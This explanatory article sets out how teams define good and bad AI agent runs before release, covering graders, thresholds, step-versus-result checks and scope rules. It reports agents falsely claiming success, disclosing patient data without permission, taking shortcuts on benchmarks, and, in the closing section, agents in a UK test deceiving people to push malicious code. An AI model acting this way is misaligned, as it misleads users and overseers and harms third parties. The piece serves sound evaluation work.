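# Deciding what counts as a good or bad AI agent run before deployment

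## What is an agent run, and what does judging one involve?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. It might search a database, run code or send an email, then use the result to choose its next step. The US standards institute NIST (2026) describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model its tools. Before developers release an agent, they set it a series of test tasks, called evaluations or evals, and sort the results into good and bad. Hamin and Edelman (2025), writing for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, say evaluations serve to track trends in what models can do and to inform decisions about real-world use. Anyone deciding whether an agent may deal with real customers needs a standard that defines a good result and states how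 often a bad one is tolerable.

Testing a chatbot on a single question is fairly simple because there is one input and one output to check. Agents are harder to test. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that they act over many turns and change their surroundings as they go, so an early mistake can spread through everything that follows. Evaluators therefore have to judge a whole episode of work.

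### The parts of a test

A task is a single test with defined inputs and conditions for success. For customer-service agents, a task usually includes a description of the customer's situation, the starting state of the database, and the behaviour the designers expect, sometimes down to the sequence of tool calls (*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, 2026). All tasks in one domain, such as a shop or an airline, use the same tools and written company policy.

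A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. A model's output varies between attempts at the same task, so evaluators usually collect several runs of each task. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the messages, the tool calls and their results, and any reasoning the model makes visible. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends. In Anthropic's example, an agent finishes by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

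A criterion is one condition that a run must meet. A grader is the code, model or person that applies a criterion to a run, and the resulting judgement, usually pass or fail, is the verdict. The test harness is the software that gives the agent its instructions and tools, records each step, calls the graders and adds up the results. The agent also has its own scaffolding, so a test measures the model and scaffolding together, and the verdicts may not apply to the same model in a different product.

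### The refund agent

In a hypothetical example, an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests by chat. The agent has four tools: it can verify a customer's identity, look up an order, issue a refund, and hand the conversation to a human colleague. The shop's policy lets it refund up to $100 on an order after it has verified the customer's identity. It must pass any larger claim to a human colleague without refunding any of it.

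The refund tool enforces neither rule; it pays whatever sum the agent enters. Real test suites contain similar gaps by design. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. Its tools enforce some of the company's restrictions, but the agent has to apply others itself from the written policy. A second language model plays the customer, following a script hidden from the agent, and cannot see the agent's tool calls.

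Suppose that the shop tests its agent in the same way and collects these four runs.

| Run | Request | What the agent does | Refund in the database | Closing message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean refund | $60 for a broken kettle | Verifies identity, looks up the order, issues $60 | $60 | "Your refund has been issued." |
| 2. Unchecked refund | $60 for a broken kettle | Looks up the order and issues $60 without verifying identity | $60 | "Your refund has been issued." |
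| 3. Justified refusal | $140 for a faulty coffee machine | Verifies identity, looks up the order, hands over to a colleague | None | "A colleague will have to decide this one." |
| 4. False claim | $60 for a broken kettle | Verifies identity, looks up the order, tries to issue $60, receives an error and stops | None | "Your refund has been issued." |

No single column is enough to sort these runs correctly. The clean refund and the unchecked refund leave identical databases. The justified refusal and the false claim leave the same refund records as each other, and three of the four runs end with the same sentence.

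In the unchecked refund, the customer was the account holder, so the money went to the right person, but only by luck. Yao and colleagues concede that their scoring can miss such failures. They call a matching database "necessary but not sufficient" for success, because an agent might process a return without first getting the explicit confirmation from the customer that the policy requires. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such runs corrupt successes. Whether they should fail depends on whether the standard covers the agent's steps as well as its results.

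A grader that counted refunds paid would mark the justified refusal as a failure, though the agent did exactly what the policy requires. This error matters most where some callers are dishonest. *FraudBench* (2026) tests banking agents against adaptive fraudsters. In its tests, the correct result may be a refusal, a handover to staff, or a fraud control that stays in place.

### Why the agent's word is not the outcome

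An agent can tell a customer that it has issued a refund when it hasn't, because the message and the refund are produced separately. The model generates the closing message as text. The refund happens only if the model also generates a tool call, the scaffolding executes it and the payment system accepts it. Nothing ensures that the message matches the database, and a customer in a chat window sees only the message.

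Failed runs often end with the agent claiming success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs by models from eight families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of these, 1,730 failed because the final state did not match the task's specification, and in 616 of the failures the agent's last message still said the job was done. These false claims occurred in about 6% of all runs, but in 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks. The count is approximate because Advani classified the closing messages by matching phrases, though a human check of 200 messages agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the system's state independently, only 3% of failures involved a false claim. This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check, but Advani warns that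 one such domain is too few to establish the cause.

Newer models have the same problem when they review files. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The agents were asked to review collections of files, and their tool calls were checked to see which files they had opened. One distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as opened. Even by this lenient measure, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs, and the final report was misleading in 80.4% of those 774. In 409 of the misleading runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, much like the refund agent's false claim. In the other 213, it didn't mention the gap.

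*MCAIR* (2026) expresses the comparison in symbols. φ_exec is 1 if the trajectory supports the conclusion that the agent completed the user's instruction, and 0 if not. φ_report is 1 if the agent's final report claims or strongly implies completion, and 0 if not. The report is faithful when φ_exec = φ_report, and it misleads the user when φ_exec = 0 and φ_report = 1. An agent that fails and says so is therefore faithful. This makes faithfulness a separate criterion from success, and a weak one on its own, because an agent that declined every refund and openly told each customer so would always be faithful.

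### Three kinds of grader

Someone or something has to apply the criteria. Anthropic divides graders into code, models and people.

A code grader for the refund agent would query the database for a $60 refund on the kettle order, and might search the tool calls for an identity check before the refund. Such checks are fast, cheap and reproducible, and when one gives a wrong result, an engineer can find out why. But they reject valid work that departs from the expected pattern, and they miss nuance. Yao and colleagues graded runs with code alone. A run scored 1 if the final database was identical to the one correct end state and the agent's replies contained certain required strings, such as "54.04" for a sum the customer had asked about; otherwise it scored 0. An agent that answered "about $54" would fail. To make this grading fair, they had to write every task so that only one end state was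 possible, and they ran each retail task more than 40 times to find instructions that were still ambiguous.

A model grader is a language model that reads all or part of the trajectory and judges it against written criteria. It can handle free-form language and assess things that no database query can check, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. However, it costs more than code, can give different verdicts on the same run, and needs to be calibrated against human judgement. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) adds that the verdicts inherit the grading model's biases.

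This weakness shows when model graders have to detect false claims of success. Advani asked five models to tell false claims from real successes, under several sets of instructions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the best combination of model and instructions scored 0.64. Confident closing language, which false claims contain, swayed the graders. Stronger models have come out since, and these graders saw only text, not the database, so other model graders may do better. The result is still a good reason to use a query instead of a model when a query could settle the question. Smyth and colleagues divided the work more sensibly, using code to list the files the agent had opened and then a model to compare the agent's report with that list.

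Human graders set the reference for the other two. Anthropic calls their judgement the gold standard and recommends it for calibrating model graders, but it is slow and expensive, and experts for specialised work may be hard to find. People also disagree and get tired. El Filali and Bedar note that crowd-sourced preferences can favour long or assertive answers over accurate ones, so a casual reader may also be misled by a confident closing message.

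Most teams will need a mixture of graders. For a refund task similar to this one, Anthropic sketches a set in which code checks that the agent verified identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and sent a confirmation, while a model judges empathy and clarity. The team must then choose how to combine the results. The unchecked refund fails if every criterion is compulsory, but it passes if the five criteria carry equal weight and the pass mark is 80%, because it misses only one and scores exactly 80%.

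### Verdict, threshold and release

The verdict on a run is a judgment of whether one attempt met the criteria. The acceptance threshold applies to many runs. It is the rate of passes or failures at which the team judges the agent fit for a stated use, for instance at least 95% of refund runs passing. The team has to specify whether the threshold counts single runs or several runs in a row, because the rates can be very different. By Anthropic's arithmetic, an agent that passes 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of passing three runs in a row (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). The right threshold also depends on the purpose of the test. Anthropic expects a pass rate near 100% on tasks that an agent already handles, and a low one at first on tasks meant to be hard for it.

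The release decision sets what the agent may do in the world, and it draws on facts that no run contains, such as how much a wrong refund costs, whether the shop can reverse it, and whether there are enough staff to take the cases that the agent hands over. El Filali and Bedar separate risk assessment, which sets out the possible harms and what an organisation will accept, from evaluation, which tests whether failures occur and how often. The results then help the organisation decide whether to approve the agent, widen or narrow its permissions, or withdraw it. If nobody is available to take the handovers, the shop might hold back an agent that met its threshold. It might also release an agent that missed the threshold for the $100 job, but with a $20 limit and a person approving each payment. That agent has still missed the threshold, and nobody needs to re-mark its failed runs to justify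 the launch.

Separating these decisions makes it easier to see where people disagree. Two managers may agree that the unchecked refund is a failure but disagree about whether one such failure in 500 runs is tolerable. Or they may agree on both points but disagree about whether to launch before Christmas.

### Why the standard has to come first

A pass rate means little unless the team has stated beforehand what a pass is and what rate it needs. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the agent should handle unusual cases. If the shop's policy had said only "refund up to $100", one engineer might approve of sending the whole $140 claim to a colleague, while another might expect the agent to pay $100 at once and pass on the remaining $40. Whether the justified refusal passed would then depend on who wrote the grader. A team that sets the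 threshold after seeing the results can also fit it to them. If 184 of 200 runs pass, or 92%, a team that had committed to 95% knows that the agent fell short, but a team with no prior figure may settle on 90%, and could just as easily have settled on 85% had the result been 87%. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of public AI evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define precisely, in advance, what they are measuring, because this keeps the results interpretable and limits the claims that anyone can draw from them. It leaves agent tests largely to other guidance but says that its practices apply to many of them. El Filali and Bedar recommend starting while success criteria can still be "shaped rather than retrofitted". Anthropic's check for the wording of an individual task is that two experts in the field, working independently,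 should reach the same verdict.

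## Should a run be judged by its result, by its steps, or by both?

Two experts can agree on every fact of the unchecked refund and still disagree about whether the run was good, because the result was good but the steps were not. A team has to decide which of these counts, and there are good arguments on both sides.

### The case for the result

Anthropic's engineers say it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". They found that tests requiring a set sequence of tool calls are brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. For example, the shop's policy requires the refund agent to check the customer's identity before giving a refund, but doesn't specify when to look up the order. If an engineer required every run to match a good run that checked identity first, an agent that looked up the order first would fail,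 even though it broke no rule and the customer received the same $60.

Variation between an agent's runs makes this worse. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that the same request can produce different but equally acceptable responses, so there is often no single correct one to compare against. A test that accepts only one route will therefore fail some good runs by chance. It may also penalise a newer model for finding a better route, even though the customer cares about the result.

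### The case for the steps

Sometimes a run's result does not show the harm it caused. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *CXBench*, a set of customer-service tests for regulated industries. A customer tells a bank about a transaction he did not authorise. Under US rules, if the bank wants written confirmation of a spoken report, it must tell the customer so at the time and give him the address to send it to. Two agents could file identical disputes even if only one gave this notice, and the other agent's customer might never learn that he had to write.

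Judging by results also rewards luck. Suppose one caller in 100 is an impostor, in both the shop's tests and its real traffic, and an agent does everything well except that it never verifies identity. The agent would pay every impostor who asked, but it would still pass 99% of the result checks because the other callers are who they say they are.

Huo and colleagues stress how much good runs can differ, but they still want teams to base their testing on trajectories, because many failures are visible only there. *Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by Google engineers on agents that search for information, puts "correctness of the process" above "plausibility of the result". It bases this position on known failure types and reports no experiment of its own.

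The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic objects to requiring a fixed sequence of steps, but its own sketch of a refund test requires a call to the identity tool. A rule such as "verify identity before any refund" constrains one part of the agent's path and leaves the rest open. In practice, people writing a standard have to decide how much of the path it should fix.

### From end states to whole trajectories

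An end-state check does not prescribe the agent's steps. It compares a fact about the environment after the run with the value the task calls for, such as a $60 refund for the kettle or no refund for the coffee machine. The simplest form of this check is easy to pass by accident. An agent that ignored the coffee-machine customer would pass because it issued no refund.

A team can close that gap by listing required and forbidden end states. For the coffee machine, the required state would be an open case in a colleague's queue. The forbidden states might include a refund on any other order, or refunds totaling more than $100 on one order. A required state can also have alternatives. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), a test of agents that help patients obtain care, groups acceptable end states, and a run has to reach at least one state from each group. The shop could likewise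 accept either a $60 refund or, if the payment system was down, a handover to a colleague.

An end state can also show which steps a run took if those steps leave records. If the identity tool wrote a timestamped entry to the customer's account, a query could compare that time with the time of the refund. In the shop's current system, the tool writes no entry, so a query can't make this comparison.

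The next method is to list required and forbidden actions. A grader searches the trajectory for the required call to the identity tool and for any forbidden attempt to refund more than $100. This catches attempts that another system blocked, which an end-state check would miss. But finding a call doesn't show that it succeeded. The run with the false claim contains every call the kettle task requires, so it would pass a grader that ignored the refund tool's error message.

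An ordering rule adds sequence. Write the run as a list of events e₁, e₂, …, eₙ. Let verified(c) mean that an identity check on customer c succeeded, and let refund(c, a) mean that the agent called the refund tool to pay customer c a sum of a dollars. The shop's rule is then:

For every j, if eⱼ = refund(c, a), there is some i < j such that eᵢ = verified(c).

The letter c appears on both sides so that the agent cannot verify one customer and pay another. The check must also succeed, because a failed check should not allow a refund. A run with no refund satisfies the rule automatically. That is correct for the justified refusal, but an agent that did nothing would also pass every time. An ordering rule therefore needs to be paired with a rule that requires a result.

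Longer chains work the same way. Yu and colleagues require the agent to write a draft, get the customer's confirmation, and then submit that same draft. Someone has to derive these sequences from the policy, and a person working alone may mistake their own habits for rules. For *PolicyGuide* (2026), a system that steers agents through company procedures, two authors independently derived the required sequences from the source policy and a support manual, then discussed where their versions differed.

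A reference trajectory specifies more of the steps. The team records or writes one good run and compares the tool calls in later runs with it. An exact match requires the same calls in the same order and no others. An in-order match requires all the reference calls in the right order but allows extra calls. An any-order match requires only that all the reference calls appear, in any order. Suppose the reference run for the kettle verifies identity, looks up the order and refunds $60. Three variations on this run show what each comparison gets wrong.

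| What the agent does | Exact match | In-order match | Any-order match | Ordering rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies, looks up the order twice, refunds | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Looks up the order, verifies, refunds | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Looks up the order, refunds, then verifies | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Only the last agent broke the shop's policy, because it paid first and checked afterwards. The exact match fails that run but also fails the two harmless ones, the in-order match also fails one harmless run, and the any-order match passes all three. The ordering rule classifies every run correctly because it contains only what the policy requires. *Beyond Task Completion* points out that comparing tool calls can confirm that an agent used the right tools with the right parameters, but cannot show whether it told the customer the truth about a price or a rule.

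That requires a person or a model to judge the whole trajectory against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rubric can specify as much or as little of the path as its authors choose, and the judgments are only as good as the grader's reading of the trajectory.

The methods give the following verdicts on the shop's four runs. The reference steps for the coffee machine are to verify identity, look up the order and hand over.

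| Method | Clean refund | Unchecked refund | Justified refusal | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-state check on refunds | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Required and forbidden end states | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Required and forbidden actions (calls only) | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Ordering rule | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Exact match | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| In-order match | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
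| Any-order match | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Rubric, if the grader reads the tool results correctly | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Required and forbidden end states plus ordering rule | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Every method that checks only the result passes the run with the unchecked refund, and every method that checks only the calls passes the run with the false claim. Specifying more of the path doesn't help catch the false claim, because even an exact match compares what the agent tried to do, not what happened. Two short code checks, one of the end state and one of the order of the calls, classify all four runs correctly without a model grader. However, they fail the run with the false claim only because the refund is missing, so the separate faithfulness criterion is still needed to judge the misleading message.

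### How far end states can go

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Surge AI, is the most demanding published example of end-state grading. Each of its 65 tasks places an agent in a fictional company with files, email, a calendar and other office tools. The agent receives an ordinary request, such as dealing with the day's unread emails, and must follow a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Every task has its own version of the handbook, with different limits or different people in authority, so a model cannot rely on a memorized policy.

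Code checks all 824 of the benchmark's criteria against the final state. The 592 expected-output criteria require something to be present, and the 232 incorrect-behaviour criteria require something to be absent. In one task, the agent has to schedule three exit interviews in a calendar that already holds 283 events. The expected-output criteria require the three interviews to be at the right times. The incorrect-behaviour criteria require exactly 286 events in the calendar and exactly the original seven emails in the mailbox, so an agent that booked the interviews but also sent an unrequested email would fail.

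Panavas and colleagues tested 30 configurations of 20 models, with four runs per task, and counted a run as a pass only if it met every criterion. On their July 2026 leaderboard, the best configuration, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of runs. The best from any other developer was GPT-5.6 Sol at 23.5%. Allowing one failed criterion per run roughly doubled the leading models' scores. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, rose from 21.9% to about 46%. Many failed runs therefore missed only one criterion, but that criterion was often an approval or a limit on what the agent could do.

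The failures also show why a check on steps cannot replace a check on results. One handbook required a manager's approval for any unresolved item over $5,000. The agent found an approval message for a $7,500 item and looked up who had posted it. It mistook the poster, a junior analyst who had incurred the expense, for the company's finance controller and cleared the item. A grader that only checked whether the agent had looked up the approver would have passed this run.

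The design's criteria cover the final state but not the order of events, so an agent that acted first and got approval later could pass if the records ended up the same.

### How often do successful runs break procedure?

Several studies have counted the runs that reached the right result but broke a rule on the way. These make up between under 1% and over 90% of successful runs, largely because the studies define a broken rule differently.

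Vasudevan and colleagues graded runs by code alone. They built 47 simulated cases from the records of real patient advocates, who deal with insurers and clinics on a patient's behalf. At each action, their software checked whether the agent had the necessary permission at that moment, whether it had confirmed the facts it was using, and whether the case prohibited the action. Fourteen models made 1,974 runs, of which 921 reached every required outcome, but 254 of those (28%) broke at least one rule. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but it did so while following procedure in only 52.5% of its runs.

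In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter let the agent contact his primary care office. The agent later booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and claimed that his earlier consent covered this. The agent reached a required outcome by disclosing private information without permission.

Successful runs that broke rules took longer than valid ones, at 80 steps against 56, which suggests that the agents were not breaking rules to save effort. When the same model attempted the same case, the invalid run was still six steps longer on average. A limit on the number of steps would therefore be a poor way to find rule-breaking runs.

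Yu and colleagues report a much higher share, 80%. Seven models made 840 runs on 120 tasks, and 466 of the 582 runs that reached the right result failed the check on procedure. But 329 of the 466 failed only because a model grader flagged a problem, typically in the agent's wording, and any problem, however minor, was enough to fail a run. The other 137 broke the coded rules. They make up 24% of the 582, which is close to the figure from the patient cases. The model grader's verdict matched a human expert's on 88% of 120 runs, but the researchers had used those runs to refine the grader, so its accuracy on new runs may be lower.

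Another of their comparisons supports Anthropic's warning about rigid tests. Normally, software submitted each form after the customer confirmed it, and 20.83% of GPT-5.4's runs passed on both result and procedure. When the agent submitted the forms itself, only 0.83% passed. A few checks specific to this way of submitting caused nearly all of the drop. When the researchers removed them, the pass rate rose to 18.33%, and the remaining difference from 20.83% could be due to chance.

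*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports that few successful runs on the airline tasks of τ²-bench broke a coded rule, 1 of 152 in one set and 10 of 189 in another. The rates are low because a forbidden change to the database usually makes the final database wrong too, so the run fails the end-state check and doesn't count as a success. But another model, running without safeguards, broke a rule in 17 of 98 successes on the same tasks. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, 71 of 570 successes (12%) contained a violation.

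*Beyond Task Completion* found violations in far more of the successful runs on the original τ-bench, between 27% and 78% depending on the model and the domain. It used a model grader that also counted false statements, such as a made-up price or a misquoted rule, which leave no trace in the database. The researchers read all 131 airline cases the grader flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. The two studies used different models and benchmark versions, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is too wide to ignore. In airline tasks, reviewers will find many more violations if they read what the agent told the customer than if they check only the database.

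*Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) reports the highest share. Of the 164 runs that passed every check on the final state, 151 (92%) failed a check on the trajectory. The paper also says that the seriousness of each deviation depends on the domain. *PolicyGuide* reports a share in the middle. In its telecom tests, 52 of the 142 successful runs (37%) broke a procedural rule, even with the system guiding the agent.

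These percentages are not general rates for AI agents, but they support checking the steps wherever a breach would leave the final state unchanged. Checking the steps as well adds little if the breach would show up in the database anyway.

### Partial credit, weights and vetoes

A run that meets some criteria and misses others still needs a single verdict or score. Anthropic lists three options: requiring the run to meet every criterion, requiring its weighted score to reach a pass mark, or using a hybrid of the two.

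Partial credit gives a run marks for the parts it got right. Anthropic recommends it for tasks with several components. A support agent that understands the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately, and engineers improving the agent need to see the difference. But partial credit can mislead people deciding whether to release the agent. If the agent completes the earlier steps, then falsely claims to have issued the refund and the customer believes it, the run would still get most of the marks.

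Weighted scores have a more serious problem. With the equal weights and 80% pass mark described earlier, good marks elsewhere make up for the missing identity check. A weighted score can even rank such a run above one that broke no rule. Suppose the shop sets the pass mark at 0.75 and compares the unchecked refund with a second run, in which the agent followed the policy but was slow and explained itself badly.

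| Criterion | Weight | Unchecked refund | Slow but compliant run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Identity verified before refund | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clear explanation | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Polite tone | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten turns or fewer | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted score | | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The agent passes the run in which it broke the rule, but fails the one in which it followed the rule. Averaging over many runs makes the breach even harder to see. If 98 runs score 1.0 and two runs with unchecked refunds score 0.8 each, the mean is 0.996.

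A veto prevents this trade. The score becomes v × Σwᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ is 1 if the run meets criterion i and 0 if not, wᵢ is that criterion's weight, and v is 0 if the agent did something forbidden and 1 otherwise. The unchecked refund now scores 0, while the compliant run still scores 0.7. The mean over the 100 runs is still a healthy-looking 0.98, so the team should also report the number of vetoed runs.

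*Beyond Task Completion* uses a veto of this kind. It multiplies success, scored 0 or 1, by six other 0-or-1 scores for things such as obeying the policy and reporting data accurately, so a single zero cancels the success. On the retail tasks, the veto reversed the ranking of two models. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 0.68 to 0.61 without it, but lost by 0.16 to 0.27 with it. The veto ignores severity, as the authors concede, so misquoting a rule cancels a run just as making a forbidden payment does.

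Sinha and colleagues propose a softer version for graders that give each step a probability of being right. It scores the run by its lowest step probability instead of the average. If nine steps have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.40, the average is 0.93, so the run looks sound even though the weak step could ruin it. The minimum of 0.40 makes that risk visible.

Adding up failures can also make a score too harsh by counting the same mistake several times. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* traced failed checks back to their causes and found that an average of 6.34 failed checks per run came from 2.65 underlying errors. If a team weights each check separately, an early mistake will lower the score more than a late one because more checks come after it.

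For a release decision, it is usually best to combine vetoes and weights. Vetoes should cover a short list of acts that the team would not accept at any level of quality, and weights can cover the rest. The same distinction would improve the one-failure allowance in HANDBOOK.md, which currently treats a missing approval the same as a missing spreadsheet column. A team could apply the allowance only to the expected-output criteria and permit no failures on the forbidden list.

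### Which method fits which task?

If staff can easily find and undo a bad result, judging a run by its end state is usually enough. An agent that sorts support tickets into folders can take any route, because someone can move a misfiled ticket. The team should still list forbidden end states, such as deleted tickets, because an agent can sort every ticket correctly and still damage something else.

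Irreversible actions need a check at the moment the agent acts. Vasudevan and colleagues give the example of releasing medical records to the wrong party. If the agent sent the records and obtained the patient's consent an hour later, the final state would contain both the consent and the disclosure, and an end-state check might find nothing wrong. A rule requiring consent before disclosure would fail the run, and that failure should override passing results on other checks.

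How much a team should specify beyond the result depends on how many paths are valid. When many are, the team should specify only the step order that the policy requires. When a regulation or contract prescribes a single procedure, a reference trajectory is easier to write than a long list of rules, and an in-order match allows harmless extra calls. An exact match makes sense only when an extra call is itself harmful, such as when each call sends another payment. Rubrics suit the parts of a task whose acceptable answers can't be listed in advance, such as an explanation or an apology.

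The refund agent can handle a request correctly in many ways, but a refund is hard to reverse because the shop is unlikely to recover money from an impostor. The agent's standard should therefore specify required and forbidden end states and fail any run that breaks the ordering rule, while allowing the agent to look up the order at any point. The shop could also change the refund tool so that it blocks any payment until the identity check succeeds. Panavas and colleagues recommend such hard controls outside the model. The agent could then no longer make an unchecked refund, so the team could judge most refund runs by their results.

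## How are the limits on an agent's conduct written into the standard?

The shop could build the identity check into its software, but a team can't do that with every limit. The shop's lookup tool, for instance, must be able to open any order, because nobody knows which customer will write in next. The remaining limits must be written down so that the agent can follow them and a grader can apply them. Together they set the agent's scope, meaning the actions it is authorized to take and the systems and data it is authorized to use for the task.

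### What a scope statement covers

An agent's scope is usually narrower than its access. The refund agent has a tool that can pay $5,000, but it is authorized to pay only $100. The Australian Government's technical standard for agentic AI requires agencies to check that agents operate within their "pre-defined constraints and access controls", so someone has to define those constraints before the test. The same standard counts systems, data sources, integrations and governance constraints as parts of an agent's environment.

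A permission should therefore name an action as well as a tool. "May use the order database" could cover reading, editing or exporting every order in it, while "may read the order that the customer asks about" covers much less. The team then needs to list forbidden acts for any permitted tool that could do something unacceptable, such as the refund tool.

Side effects are changes that the task doesn't call for, such as a new delivery address on the customer's account. Nobody can list them all, but a team can set a default, for example that the agent may change only the refund record and the colleagues' queue. HANDBOOK.md applies this kind of default with its exact count of calendar events.

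The statement also has to specify when the agent should stop or ask. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, calls for a model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". A grader can't apply "as appropriate" consistently, so the team has to list the cases in which the agent should ask. For example, if an order contains two kettles at different prices, the refund agent should ask which one broke before it pays.

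Finally, the agent needs an acceptable way to fail. If a run passes only when the task is completed, an agent that has run out of permitted methods will fail if it stops, so it loses nothing by trying a forbidden one. The shop already accepts a handover, as in the justified refusal.

### How CAISI rewrote its rules

Rules for an agent's conduct are hard to write. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own test records for cheating, it found that some of its instructions were too broad and others left out rules it had meant to apply.

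Both faults appeared in CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack test systems through known software flaws listed in the public CVE catalogue. In the old prompt, CAISI restricted agents to the information, files and machines it had provided, and told them they would fail if they looked up exploits or further details of the flaw online. Read literally, this barred agents from downloading the target's source code, which human researchers often do and CAISI considered reasonable. The prompt also lacked an instruction to use the flaw in question, so an agent could cause the required damage another way.

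CAISI replaced the old wording with two labelled rules, which change the position as follows.

| What the agent does | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads and inspects the target's source code | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Looks up a detailed analysis of the flaw | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Looks up code that exploits the flaw | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Causes the required outcome with a generic denial-of-service attack | No rule | The attempt fails |

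In Cybench challenges, agents search for a hidden string called a flag. CAISI failed to tell agents that they couldn't search the internet for flags or walkthroughs. An agent that found an answer online therefore broke no stated rule, while a more cautious agent might score lower because it avoided such searches.

CAISI now advises evaluators to state "all and only the rules" that they intend to enforce. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose two equally skilled models can each exploit 50 of 100 flaws using the files provided, and another 20 if they download the source code. The prompt forbids outside material, but the evaluators don't check. The model that obeys scores 50 and the one that doesn't scores 70, so a difference in obedience looks like a difference in skill. If the evaluators allowed the download, both models would score 70. If they enforced the ban, both would score 50, which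 would be a fair comparison but would understate what a real attacker could do with either model.

CAISI also moved its rules into clearly marked blocks and stopped using those blocks for hints, so both agents and graders can tell requirements from suggestions. With the new prompts, CAISI's automated review of trajectories raised fewer false alarms. If breaches are rare, CAISI suggests that evaluators find and discard the affected runs. If breaches are common, it suggests adding a model grader that automatically fails any run that breaks a rule.

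The new wording is still ambiguous. It lets the agent inspect the source code but not look up additional information about the flaw. Source code often comes with a history of past changes, which may include the fix, and two graders could disagree about whether the agent is allowed to read that entry. CAISI found that model graders did best when they had concrete examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and those examples should include borderline cases like this one.

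Scope also includes conditions that never appear in a prompt, such as internet access. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It discovered the difference only by reading trajectories others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a setting. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, but in cyber tests it lets agents install software packages and visit approved sites.

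### The AISI incident of July 2026

Eight months after CAISI published that policy, a British test with much looser limits went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that each agent had to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. To measure the models' full capabilities, it switched off their developers' filters against cyber misuse and gave the agents open internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests.

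In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceived people to get it approved. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agents used the internet connection AISI had given them and did not break out of their test environment.

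AISI had opened that connection so that agents could download tools, but it had not restricted them to that purpose. It also had not specifically told them to avoid other uses of the open internet or social engineering (manipulating people to gain access or help). AISI says the need for such instructions had not previously been clear with models that had alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. The prompt also encouraged persistence, which is sensible if the agent knows which methods are prohibited. A reader's comment on *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a line that told agents to "try different methods and tools" if their first approach failed.

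According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), some of the prompts also mistakenly prohibited use of the network that the agent needed for the intended solution. Under those instructions, the agent had no permitted way to succeed. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, but this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions.

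The risk review had failed as well. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities advanced. A more capable agent can do more harm with the same permissions, so a team that reuses last year's scope with this year's model is taking a new risk.

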